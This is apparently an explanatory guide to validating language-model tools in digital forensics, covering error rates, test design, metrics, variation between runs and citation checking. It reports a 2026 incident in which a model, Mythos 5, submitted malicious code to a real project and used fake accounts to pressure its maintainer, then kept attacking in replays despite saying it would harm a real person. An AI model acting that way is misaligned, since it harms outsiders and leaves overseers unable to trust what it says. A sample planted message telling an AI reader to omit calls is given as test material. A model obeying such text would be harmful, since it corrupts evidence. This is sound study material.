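Lyle and colleagues concluded from tests of more than 250 tools that most work as intended, with only minor anomalies. Search tools missed some text in 16-bit Unicode, an encoding that can represent most of the world's scripts, but returned no false hits. The most serious failure was in SafeBack 2.0, an imaging program, which in one configuration copied only 2,097,270 of a disk's 17,921,835 sectors but reported success.

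A tool can also attach correct information to the wrong item. Lyle and colleagues give the example of a faulty browser-history tool that reports 75 searches for "how to murder your wife". The user had searched for that once, and the count of 75 belonged to the next entry, "history of Rome". A language model could make the same mistake by assigning K-88's time to M-412.

Errors in conventional tools are mostly systematic, meaning the tool fails whenever a particular condition occurs. Lyle and colleagues think that an error rate is useful only for random errors, and that for systematic errors examiners should work out what can go wrong and guard against it. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for examiners, similarly warns in *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* that statistical error rates can be misleading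 in this field.

A language model makes both systematic and random errors. It might misread every timestamp near midnight, or misread a particular timestamp only in some runs. Examiners therefore need error rates broken down by condition, because a model with a low average error rate can still fail on most cases of one type.

### Validation in the laboratory

Laboratories that want accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, must validate their methods. *Method validation in digital forensics*, guidance for England and Wales updated in 2024, sets out ten steps, from writing down what users need to planning how to introduce the method. The guidance treats the operator as part of the method. For Reed's phone, the laboratory should therefore test the parser, search tool, prompt and model together with Hale's check of the cited rows. If Hale reliably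 catches wrong dates, the whole method may be good enough even if the model alone is not.

The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, *Forensic science activities*, requires laboratories to set their acceptance criteria before testing starts, so that they can't lower the standard after seeing the results. Someone who neither developed the method nor ran the tests must evaluate those results. For methods that rely on interpretation, the code recommends tests against representative ground truth, meaning cases whose correct answers the testers already know.

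SWGDE's *Minimum Requirements for Testing Tools Used in Digital and Multimedia Forensics* (2024) describes three kinds of test: running a tool on a known dataset, comparing it with another tool, and checking its output against other data. Comparing tools helps when nobody can build a known dataset, but even independently developed tools can share a fault, and two language models trained on much the same text may share quite a few faults. Comparing the model's list of contacts with the rows from an SQL query is probably more informative, since the two methods tend to fail in different ways.

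SWGDE's testing guidance does not cover software used for interpretation, which would include a model that judges whether a message is a threat. SWGDE's *Current Documents*, which has entries up to July 2026, still lists the 2024 version of the guidance and has no title about language models.

### What changes with a language model

The prompt affects the result, so it is part of the tool. A laboratory should validate a fixed template with blanks for the names, date and time zone. SWGDE recommends testing in-house tools on different data from those used to develop them, and the same should apply to prompts. If an examiner rewords a prompt until the model gets 20 practice cases right, a perfect score on those 20 means very little. If examiners will type their own questions, the laboratory needs to test many wordings, preferably collected from the people who will use the system.

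The wording of a model's answers varies, so a tester can't check them just by comparing their text with an expected answer. Checking is easier if the model returns a list of item labels, such as K-88 and M-412, separately from its explanation. A script can then compare the labels with the correct list.

The range of possible inputs is also much wider. *Method validation in digital forensics* contrasts finding JPEG images by file extension, which is simple to test, with finding all photographs, which may take a lot of testing. Finding all contact between two people is even more open-ended, because they may use slang, nicknames or several languages. The laboratory has to state which apps, languages and types of record its tests covered.

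The test cases should include a few hostile inputs. Lyle and colleagues note that people could put code on their own devices to make forensic tools misbehave, which had been demonstrated but not seen in real cases. With a language model, an ordinary text message might be enough, such as one telling any AI that reads it to leave out calls from Novak.

### When to validate again

SWGDE recommends retesting most analysis tools after a major update. The Forensic Science Regulator requires revalidation when a change could influence the results. For a parser, the release notes may show which functions changed, but nobody can tell from a model's release notes whether it now reads timestamps differently. A laboratory should therefore treat every new model version as a new tool. A workable rule might be:

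| Change | Action |
|---|---|
| Model version, quantization, prompt, settings, parser or search tool | Run the full test set again |
| GPU or serving software | Run a fixed sample, then the full set if any finding changes |
| New app, language or type of question | Add test cases for it before using the system |
| Hosted model that may change without notice | Run the fixed sample before and after each case |

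FCN (2023), a forensic network for UK police, calls validation "complex and onerous" and says regular revalidation is necessary because of rapid change. With a language model, most of the work is building the test cases. Once a script can run and score them, repeating the test mainly takes computer time.

### A test of timeline analysis

In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) adapted NIST's approach to language models. They chose timeline analysis, in which examiners arrange events from many sources chronologically to work out what someone did. A user on a Windows 11 virtual machine downloaded Firefox, searched Google for SQL injection (a hacking technique), opened a tutorial and shut the machine down. The researchers recorded the screen and took notes. They then used Plaso, a forensic tool, to produce a timeline, and gave ChatGPT-4o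 about 2,000 lines of it because the whole timeline was too long.

The correct answers for text searches came from the standard command grep. Those for suspicious events came from matching seven keywords to entries by hand. Those for summaries came from the checked output of dftpl, a program that combines low-level entries into events such as "file download". ChatGPT did each task with and without the corresponding help (the grep command, the keywords or dftpl).

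The researchers scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on machine translation and summarisation. Both count the *n*-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that an answer shares with a reference text:

*ROUGE-N* = shared *n*-grams / *n*-grams in the reference

*BLEU* = *BP* × exp(Σₙ *wₙ* ln *pₙ*)

Here *pₙ* is the share of the answer's *n*-grams that also appear in the reference, with *n* usually running from one to four words, and the weights *wₙ* are usually equal. *BP*, a penalty for short answers, is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the answer. A third measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, and divides its length by that of the reference.

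| Task | BLEU without help | BLEU with help | ROUGE-1 without help | ROUGE-1 with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for specific terms | 0.847 | 0.847 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Find suspicious events | 0.147 | 0.945 | 0.144 | 0.997 |
| Summarise one type of event | 0.077 | 0.999 | 0.192 | 1.000 |
| Summarise all types of event | 0.001 | 0.743 | 0.171 | 0.786 |

(The paper's text gives a BLEU score of 1.000 for the search with help, which contradicts its own table.)

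The score of 0.999 mostly shows that ChatGPT could run dftpl, because dftpl also produced the reference answers, as Studiawan and colleagues acknowledge. The low scores are hard to interpret because some answers may have been right but worded differently from the reference answers. When ChatGPT summarised all types of event with help, it lost marks for listing correct events in a different order. The researchers concluded that it did worse than a rule-based approach with a human investigator.

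### Why word overlap can pass a false finding

Suppose the reference answer for Reed's phone is "Novak called Reed at 18:32 on 14 March 2025". Counting 18:32 as one word and ignoring capital letters, two possible answers score as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Novak called Reed at 18:32 on 15 March 2025" | No | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| "On 14 March 2025 at 18:32 Reed got a call from Novak" | Yes | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

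The false answer has eight of the reference's nine words, in the same order. The true answer also has eight, but in a different order, which lowers its other two scores. In a report with 100 sentences of this length, one wrong date would leave ROUGE-1 at about 0.999.

Studiawan and colleagues recognise that the scores measure wording, not meaning. They are adding BERTScore, which compares meanings, but a wrong date may barely lower that score either. For Reed's phone, counting the items the system wrongly lists or leaves out is much safer.

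### Empty cases, planted items and unpublished data

If every test phone contains records of contact between the two people, a system that always reports contact will seem more accurate than it is. The laboratory therefore also needs test phones whose records show no contact, to check that the system reports this correctly.

Other test phones should contain planted items that each test for a likely mistake, as "WereWolf" does in NIST's images. Examples include a message sent just after midnight local time, a call from a different person named Novak, and a number saved with and without its country code. An examiner can also plant a few invented records in a copy of a real extraction to see whether the system finds them. That copy needs its own hash and a clear label so that nobody mistakes the invented records for evidence.

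Unlike a parser, a language model may have memorised the answers to a test. NIST's images are public, and Studiawan and colleagues published their dataset and answers, so newer models may have trained on them. A laboratory should build its own test cases and keep them away from any service that trains on customers' inputs. It can also change the names, numbers and dates in a public image and test the model on both versions. If the model does much worse on the altered version, it was probably relying on memorised answers.

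Lyle and colleagues point out that constructed data have known answers but may lack the clutter and odd combinations found in real use. The Forensic Science Regulator's code has laboratories start with simulated material and then, where possible and permitted, use real casework to confirm that the method works.

### Calculating the error rates

Suppose Hale's laboratory builds 500 invented phone extractions and asks the system about contact between two people on a given date. The laboratory scores one event from each phone to keep the results independent. In 200 cases the event is a contact on that date, and in 300 it is a near miss, such as a call on the next day.

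| Event | System lists it | System leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contact | 188 | 12 | 200 |
| Near miss | 6 | 294 | 300 |

The false-negative rate is 12/200, or 6%, and the false-positive rate is 6/300, or 2%. Another 500 phones would give slightly different figures, so the laboratory should also report a confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. One standard formula is the Wilson interval:

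(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 3.5% to 10.2% for false negatives and 0.9% to 4.3% for false positives.

Suppose the laboratory had decided in advance that the upper ends must not exceed 10% for missed contacts and 5% for false ones. The system would pass on false contacts but narrowly fail on missed ones. SWGDE notes that testing is not necessarily pass or fail, and that a fault may only limit how a laboratory uses a tool. Hale could still use the system to find contacts, but could not rely on it to testify that there were no others.

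Small tests can make a system look more accurate than it is. If a system makes no errors in *n* cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a common approximation for the 95% upper confidence limit. A system with a perfect score on 50 phones could therefore still have an error rate of about 6%.

The laboratory should then look at where the errors occurred. Suppose five of the six false positives were among the 40 events within an hour of midnight. The false-positive rate for those events is 12.5%, with an interval of 5.5% to 26.1%, compared with 0.4% for the other 260. Reed sent M-415 at 00:40, which is also within an hour of midnight, so the overall rate of 2% would understate the risk of wrongly including it. The laboratory could have ordinary code convert the times before the model reads the rows, which would probably remove most of these errors. But this would also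 change the tool, so the laboratory would have to rerun all 500 cases.

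## Measuring how far the findings vary between runs

The laboratory ran the system once on each of 500 invented phones, so the error rates from that test don't show whether a second run on Reed's phone would give the same answer. To find out, the examiner has to repeat the analysis of Reed's phone under conditions that allow the answer to change.

### The objection to a fixed output

*Stochastic CHAOS* criticizes deterministic inference because greedy decoding returns one answer with no sign of how likely the others were. If the model wrongly lists M-415, it will repeat the error on every deterministic run, and the examiner may mistake this consistency for reliability. A trivial rewording of the question might give the right list just as consistently.

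The paper tested 17 models on four language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and then on reworded and slightly altered versions of the same items. Under greedy decoding, Claude kept only 79% to 82% of its original accuracy on the altered items. When the researchers drew ten answers at a moderate temperature and took the most common, it kept 85% to 91%. Because this compares one answer with a vote of ten, the gain may come from the voting rather than the temperature. Many of the models are also old, but the experiment shows that a single greedy answer can depend heavily on wording.

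An auditor still needs fixed outputs. A colleague who replays R-7 and gets different text can't tell whether someone edited the record or the model's output varied. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself accepts deterministic modes for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

Measuring variation between runs is compatible with reproducibility because a deterministic mode with fixed seeds can repeat runs even at a higher temperature. Hale can draw 20 answers with 20 recorded seeds, and a colleague with the same set-up can regenerate them all. The spread of answers shows how uncertain the model was, and each answer can still be audited.

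### Changing one factor at a time

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurements, distinguishes precision from trueness, which is how close the average result is to the correct value. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), an identical national edition of the standard's first part, lists five factors that can make results vary: the operator, the equipment, its calibration, the environment and the time between measurements. Repeatability is measured with all five held constant, and reproducibility with all five varying. A laboratory can also choose intermediate conditions, in which only some vary.

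With a language model, the factors most worth testing are the seed, the wording of the prompt, the order of the evidence, the model version and the operator. Hale starts from the record of R-7, changes one factor and runs the model again. A script then reduces each output to its findings, here the item labels listed for 14 March, and compares them with R-7's list. The results might look like this:

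| Change | Runs | Same list as R-7 |
|---|---|---|
| New seed each time, temperature 0.7 | 20 | 20 |
| Four rows in every other possible order, temperature 0 | 23 | 22 |
| Question reworded, temperature 0 | 20 | 16 |
| Newer model version, same 20 seeds, temperature 0.7 | 20 | 19 |
| Colleague on another computer, same written procedure and seeds, temperature 0.7 | 20 | 20 |

The seed runs measure repeatability at that temperature, and the colleague's runs measure reproducibility. The other three show which choices the finding depends on. If the four rewordings that failed all said Reed was "one hour ahead" without mentioning UTC, Hale can fix that phrase in the laboratory's template. Hale should also check that every rewording asks the same question, because leaving out "Reed's time" would change the correct answer.

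The seed runs need a temperature above zero because greedy decoding ignores the seed. On a deterministic system, 20 runs at temperature zero with the same input are 20 copies of one observation. But raising the temperature changes the system, so disagreement among the seed runs shows that the model gave another answer a meaningful probability, not that R-7 itself would come out differently.

Changing one factor at a time can miss combinations, such as a wording that fails only when M-415 comes last. Having only one colleague repeat the analysis is also a weak test of reproducibility. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), the current edition of the standard's second part, describes a design in which several laboratories each measure the same sample several times. This separates variation within a laboratory from variation between laboratories.

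### Agreement on text and on answers

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures for repeated runs. TARr@N is the percentage of questions on which all *N* runs give exactly the same text. TARa@N is the percentage on which all *N* runs give the same answer after a script extracts it, so "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer".

They ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. These are GPT-4o's results on three of the sets, with examples of correct answers in the prompt:

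| Questions | Same text in all 10 runs | Same answer in all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |

Nearly all the variation on logical deduction was harmless, but half the answers on college mathematics changed at least once. GPT-4o's mathematics score could have been anywhere from 44% to 88%, depending on which run supplied the answer to each question. All five models are now old, so the figures are historical, but the gap between the two measures has persisted. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test that ran 500 pairs of questions and texts 50 times each. The wording differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but a second model judged the outputs equivalent in more than 99% of cases.

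Total agreement depends on the number of runs (*N*), so a figure reported without *N* means very little. If a model adds M-415 in 20% of runs, five runs will all agree about 33% of the time, but ten runs only about 11%. The average agreement between pairs of runs avoids this problem, since it would be about 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) however many runs Hale does.

A steady overall success rate can hide changes in individual findings. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on 43 software requirements. The model's success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. An examiner should therefore also count how many runs each item appears in. If K-88 and M-412 are in all 20 lists and M-415 is in four, only M-415 is in doubt.

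### Cohen's kappa

When most items belong to one category, two runs can agree often by chance. Suppose Hale has the model label 200 messages from Novak as threats or not, and then repeats the run:

| | Run 2: threat | Run 2: not a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: threat | 6 | 4 |
| Run 1: not a threat | 4 | 186 |

The runs agree on 192 of the 200 messages, or 96%. But each run labelled only 5% of the messages as threats, so two runs that picked them at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the runs filled:

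*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This describes the result much better than 96% does, since the runs agreed on only six of the 14 messages that either labelled as a threat. Kappa is undefined if both runs put every message in the same category, so Hale should always report the four counts as well.

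### The repeatability limit for numbers

ISO 5725's first part covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, such as a sum of money. For results like these, a laboratory can calculate a repeatability limit, the largest difference to expect between two results, with 95% probability, when nothing has changed. innovation.world's *Repeatability Limit (stats)* gives the usual formula:

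*r* = 2.8 × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of repeated results. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Multiplying 1.96 by √2 gives 2.77, which rounds to 2.8.

The three Copilot answers in *Matter of Weber* (roughly $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000) have a standard deviation of about $1,530, so the limit is about $4,300. If the expert's own Copilot figure for the same question had differed from one of these by $10,000, the court would have had good reason to suspect something else had changed, such as the prompt or the model.

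Three results are far too few for a firm limit, though. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about $800 to $9,600, so the true limit could be anywhere from about $2,200 to $27,000. The formula also assumes that results follow a normal distribution, and results from language models may not. Atil and colleagues ran two models 20 times on college mathematics and found that the accuracy scores were clearly not normally distributed. A model that sometimes makes one particular mistake will produce two clusters of results, so Hale should plot the results before using the formula.

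### How many runs are enough

Suppose Hale does 20 more runs with new seeds and all 20 match R-7's list. If the true chance of a different list is *d*, the probability that all *n* runs match is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the exact upper 95% confidence limit, which 3/*n* approximates:

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 matching runs, the limit *d* is 13.9%. A model that gives a different list in nearly one run in seven would still produce 20 matching runs about 5% of the time. To lower the limit to 5%, Hale needs 59 matching runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over it. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 matching runs. If one of the 20 runs disagrees, the limit rises to 21.6%.

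R-7 took six seconds, so 59 runs would take about six minutes. If an agent works for hours on each run, the examiner may have to do fewer runs and report the much looser limit that results.

The formula applies only to independent runs that could have differed, so repeats at temperature zero and answers copied from a cache don't count. It measures only whether runs disagree, so all 59 matching lists could still be wrong.

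### Why a majority vote cannot correct a shared error

Running the model several times and taking the most common answer works well when errors are occasional. If the model wrongly includes M-415 in 20% of runs, a majority of five independent runs will include it only 5.8% of the time, and a majority of 21 only about 0.1%.

But suppose something about this phone, such as an unlabelled time column, makes the model mistake UTC for local time in 80% of runs. A majority vote over five runs will be wrong 94.2% of the time, and a vote over 21 runs about 99.9%. Voting produces the model's most common answer more consistently, whether or not that answer is right. Adding a second model may help, but not if both misread the column for the same reason.

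A vote can also hide disagreements that show the examiner where to look. If 12 of 21 runs include M-415 and nine leave it out, the examiner should settle the question by opening the row and converting the time.

### How configuration changes a study's conclusions

The danger is greater when a finding rests on thousands of labels produced by a model. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

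The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. The most common error was to miss a real effect. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were wrong nearly 70% of the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology with some configurations.

These figures assume a researcher who picks a reasonable configuration in good faith. One who tries several and reports the most convenient could reach false conclusions far more often. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Among the hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination hid the effect for 98.1%, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%.

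Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. This is compatible with those results, because a factor that matters little on average can still tip a particular result over the threshold, and the researcher could also switch models. Careful prompt writing is a weak safeguard because wording has so little effect on average. Baumann and colleagues found that just 100 human labels, used alone, kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction.

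The rates don't apply to a list of calls, where each item is easy to check. They are more relevant if Hale wants to use a model's labels for thousands of messages to testify that Novak's threats increased after a certain date. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tried. In Reed's case, Hale could write the model version, prompt and settings into the log before labelling the first message, and have a person label a random sample.

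A model's version can change without the researcher choosing to switch, and the effect can be large. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

### The replays of a July 2026 incident

Investigators have also used repeated runs to work out why a model did something. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. During the challenge, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code.

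AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs of the challenge across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. At that rate, five runs of Mythos 5 would have had about a 31% chance of including no unsanctioned actions.

AISI (2026) published its follow-up in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, with the details in a technical report. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise. They cut the saved transcript off just before the malicious submission and had software summarise it, as it routinely does in long tasks. They then added up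 to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. A simulator answered the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16, or 225 samples per model. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples with 16 statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. With so few samples, the 95% interval for that rate is about 4% to 30%.

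In separate runs, Mythos 5 was stopped at the same point and asked about the maintainer. After about four added statements, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, yet it still attacked when it resumed the task. An examiner should therefore be wary of checking a finding by asking the model whether it is sure, because its answer may not match what it does during the analysis.

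The wording of the question affected the results too. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models showed a gap between their answers and their actions. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three.

The replays also revealed a shared error that voting cannot fix. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Most commonly, the models cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files in their projects.

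The replays were experiments based on the incident, not exact repeats of it. Before adding anything, the researchers replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the original summary with neutral ones. Some models also suspected a simulation, and GPT-6 Astra did so too often to be included in the main analysis. Another model, Opus 5, classified the outputs, so its mistakes could affect the counts.

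## Checking that each cited source supports its statement

Even if every run lists the same two contacts, the model's draft report may cite the wrong rows for them or add details that no row contains. So Hale has to compare each statement with the items it cites.

### Splitting the text into claims

A sentence often contains several facts, and its citations may support only some of them. Suppose the model writes: "Novak called Reed for 59 seconds on 14 March 2025 and messaged that he was ten minutes from Reed's home, where the two men had agreed to meet." It cites K-88, M-412 and C-23. Hale splits this into atomic claims, each a single factual statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own. Hale then opens the cited rows and labels each claim:

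| Atomic claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novak called Reed on 14 March 2025 | Supported | K-88 records the call and C-23 links the number to Novak |
| The call lasted 59 seconds | Contradicted | K-88 gives 95 seconds |
| Novak messaged that he was ten minutes from Reed's home | Overstated | M-412 contains only "Ten minutes away" |
| The two men had agreed to meet there | Unsupported | No cited row mentions an agreement |

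The labels follow *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). A claim is overstated if it goes further than the evidence or leaves out a necessary qualification. Text with no factual content gets a fifth label, "excluded", and doesn't count towards the error rates.

The results depend partly on how finely Hale splits the text. Hale could split the overstated claim into a supported claim that Novak messaged "Ten minutes away" and an unsupported claim that he meant Reed's home. Error rates from two reports are therefore comparable only if the reviewers split both reports by the same written rules.

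A claim that something is absent needs a different kind of citation. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts legal answers and audits them claim by claim. One draft included the claim that a contract did not cover ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause on revenue sharing. The auditor marked the claim as unsupported. No single clause could have supported it, because a reader would have to know that nothing in the whole contract covered the subject. Likewise, to report that there was no other contact with Novak, Hale would have to cite the searches, with the saved queries and the files they covered.

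### Attribution to identified sources

Reviewers need a shared test for whether a source supports a claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed one, called attribution to identified sources, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Under this test, a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

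The statement first has to make sense by itself. In one example, a system answers a question about the musician George Harrison with "he was 25 years old". A reviewer expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, so it supports the statement, although the reader has to calculate his age.

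Suppose the draft about Reed's phone says "He messaged about half an hour later", citing M-412 and C-23. Hale expands this to "Novak sent Reed a message at 19:05 on 14 March 2025, Reed's time". Strictly, the two rows don't support the expanded statement, because M-412 gives 18:05 UTC and neither row shows Reed's time zone. The draft also needs to cite whatever record established the one-hour difference.

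Rashkin and colleagues first showed reviewers the statement without its source and asked whether they could understand it. They then showed reviewers the source and asked whether it supported all the information in the statement. This order matters because people who can see the source may unknowingly use it to fill gaps in a vague statement.

Pairs of trained reviewers agreed on attribution 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Two of the researchers labelled a small sample more strictly, and the reviewers agreed with them less often, 78% of the time on one task and 86% on another. Many of the disputes on one task were about names, such as an answer about "John Mayer" whose source said only "Mayer". Hale could face the same problem with C-23, since "Novak" might be a relative of the man the police have in mind.

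### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores the citations in a whole text. Let φ(*C*, *s*) be 1 if the sources *C*, read together, fully support statement *s*, and 0 if they don't. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support:

*recall* = Σᵢ φ(*Cᵢ*, *sᵢ*) / number of statements

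A statement with no citations scores 0. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to a supported statement:

*precision* = number of useful citations / number of citations

A citation *c* is useful if all the citations together support the statement, φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and *c* is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone, φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, and the other citations can, φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

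Here is a draft of four sentences about Reed's phone:

| Sentence | Citations | Supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number saved as Novak ends in 4471. | C-23 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The number saved as Novak called Reed on 14 March 2025. | K-88, C-23, M-415 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| The number saved as Novak sent Reed a message on 14 March 2025. | M-412 | No | 0 of 1 |
| Reed and Novak met that evening. | None | No | – |

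In the second sentence, K-88 and C-23 are each necessary, while M-415 is irrelevant because the other two rows are enough. Recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and precision is 3/5, or 0.6. Citation F1 is therefore about 0.55, using the F1 formula from AutoDFBench.

The third sentence shows a weakness in these definitions. M-412 is the right row for the message, but it scores zero because the model did not also cite C-23. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave half a point for partial support, but they judged only the first source cited for each sentence to save reviewers' time. Under that rule, the second sentence could not get full marks, because K-88 does not name Novak. Forensic findings often combine several rows, so Hale should judge a sentence's citations together.

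### Adding citations during or after writing

A model can cite passages as it writes, or software can add citations to a finished answer. Gao and colleagues tested both methods with ChatGPT on a set of ambiguous factual questions. Citation recall was 73.6% and citation precision was 72.5% when ChatGPT received five passages and cited them as it wrote. Both scores were 26.7% when it answered from memory and software then matched each sentence to the most similar passage. The answers from memory were almost as accurate, but their wording was often unlike that of any passage.

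That comparison changed both the timing of the citations and access to the passages, because the model that answered from memory never saw them. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) suggests that access mattered more. In its test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered from supplied passages and cited them, with a citation F1 of 59.7. A much smaller model then added its own citations to the same answers, with the original citations removed, and scored 59.8. Its precision was higher (65.9 against 58.1) but its recall was lower (54.8 against 61.4).

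Adding citations afterwards can therefore work if the model wrote from the evidence. But a citation that another program adds later does not show that the model used the cited row.

### Exact quotations

The model can also copy the words that support each claim, so a program can search for them in the cited source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models this way on 222 invented medical questions, with four clinical guidelines as sources. Their program accepted exact matches, matches that differed only in capital letters, symbols or formatting, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle.

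Most models could quote accurately. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. GPT-5-mini, a much smaller model, did best on this measure, at 78.3%.

In most failures, the claim included a detail that was missing from the quotation. One claim about a pregnant patient recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but the quoted recommendation for aspirin didn't include when to start. Less often, a claim made a recommendation stronger than it was in the quotation or applied it to more patients.

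Many of the quotations were too short, and the missing evidence was often nearby. When another model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. For Reed's phone, Hale can avoid some of the problems with short quotations by having software print the whole cited row, which is rarely more than a line or two.

A match proves that the quoted words are in the source, but they may not support the claim, and the words around them may change their meaning. A check that allows an ellipsis could pass "I will … be there" as a quotation from "I will not be there", so Hale should allow only continuous quotations.

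String matching is more useful for facts with a fixed form. A script can compare the length of the call in the draft with the length in K-88 and find the error without a model. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), matching settled 94.1% of the fields in generated references, such as titles and years, and a model labelled the rest. When a person relabelled 521 of those remaining fields, 80.4% of the labels matched the model's.

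### The October 2026 Android study

Das and colleagues applied claim-by-claim checking to whole forensic reports in two cases. For the first, they took a public image of an Android 13 phone, reviewed 2,192 records from it by hand, and listed 27 facts that a complete report should contain. For the second, they supplied 65 records from an LG phone belonging to one of the researchers, having decided in advance that none justified a forensic finding.

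Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 235B each wrote one report per case at temperature zero. The researchers prompted the models to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation and state any limitations. The researchers then split the six reports into 612 atomic claims.

| Case and measure | Gemini | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public case: claims | 203 | 142 | 202 |
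| Supported | 156 | 85 | 175 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 46 | 56 | 26 |
| Overstated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected facts included | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Valid citations | 168 of 189 | 0 of 135 | 145 of 189 |
| LG phone: claims | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Supported | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 15 | 3 | 21 |
| Overstated | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Excluded | 0 | 17 | 0 |

After 17 claims were excluded, 595 substantive claims remained. The evidence supported 424 of these (71.26%), while 167 (28.07%) were unsupported or contradicted. Only four of the 167 were contradicted, so most of the models' errors were claims that went beyond the evidence.

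Llama's report on the public case shows why a reviewer needs to score facts and citations separately. It included every expected fact but had no valid citations. The researchers still labeled 85 of its claims as supported because they compared them with the whole body of evidence, not only with the cited record. They explain that some invalid citations had the wrong identifier or format, while others pointed to evidence outside the accepted set, but they don't say which problem Llama had. A score of exactly zero suggests a consistent formatting fault. Either way, a reader could not have used its citations to find the evidence.

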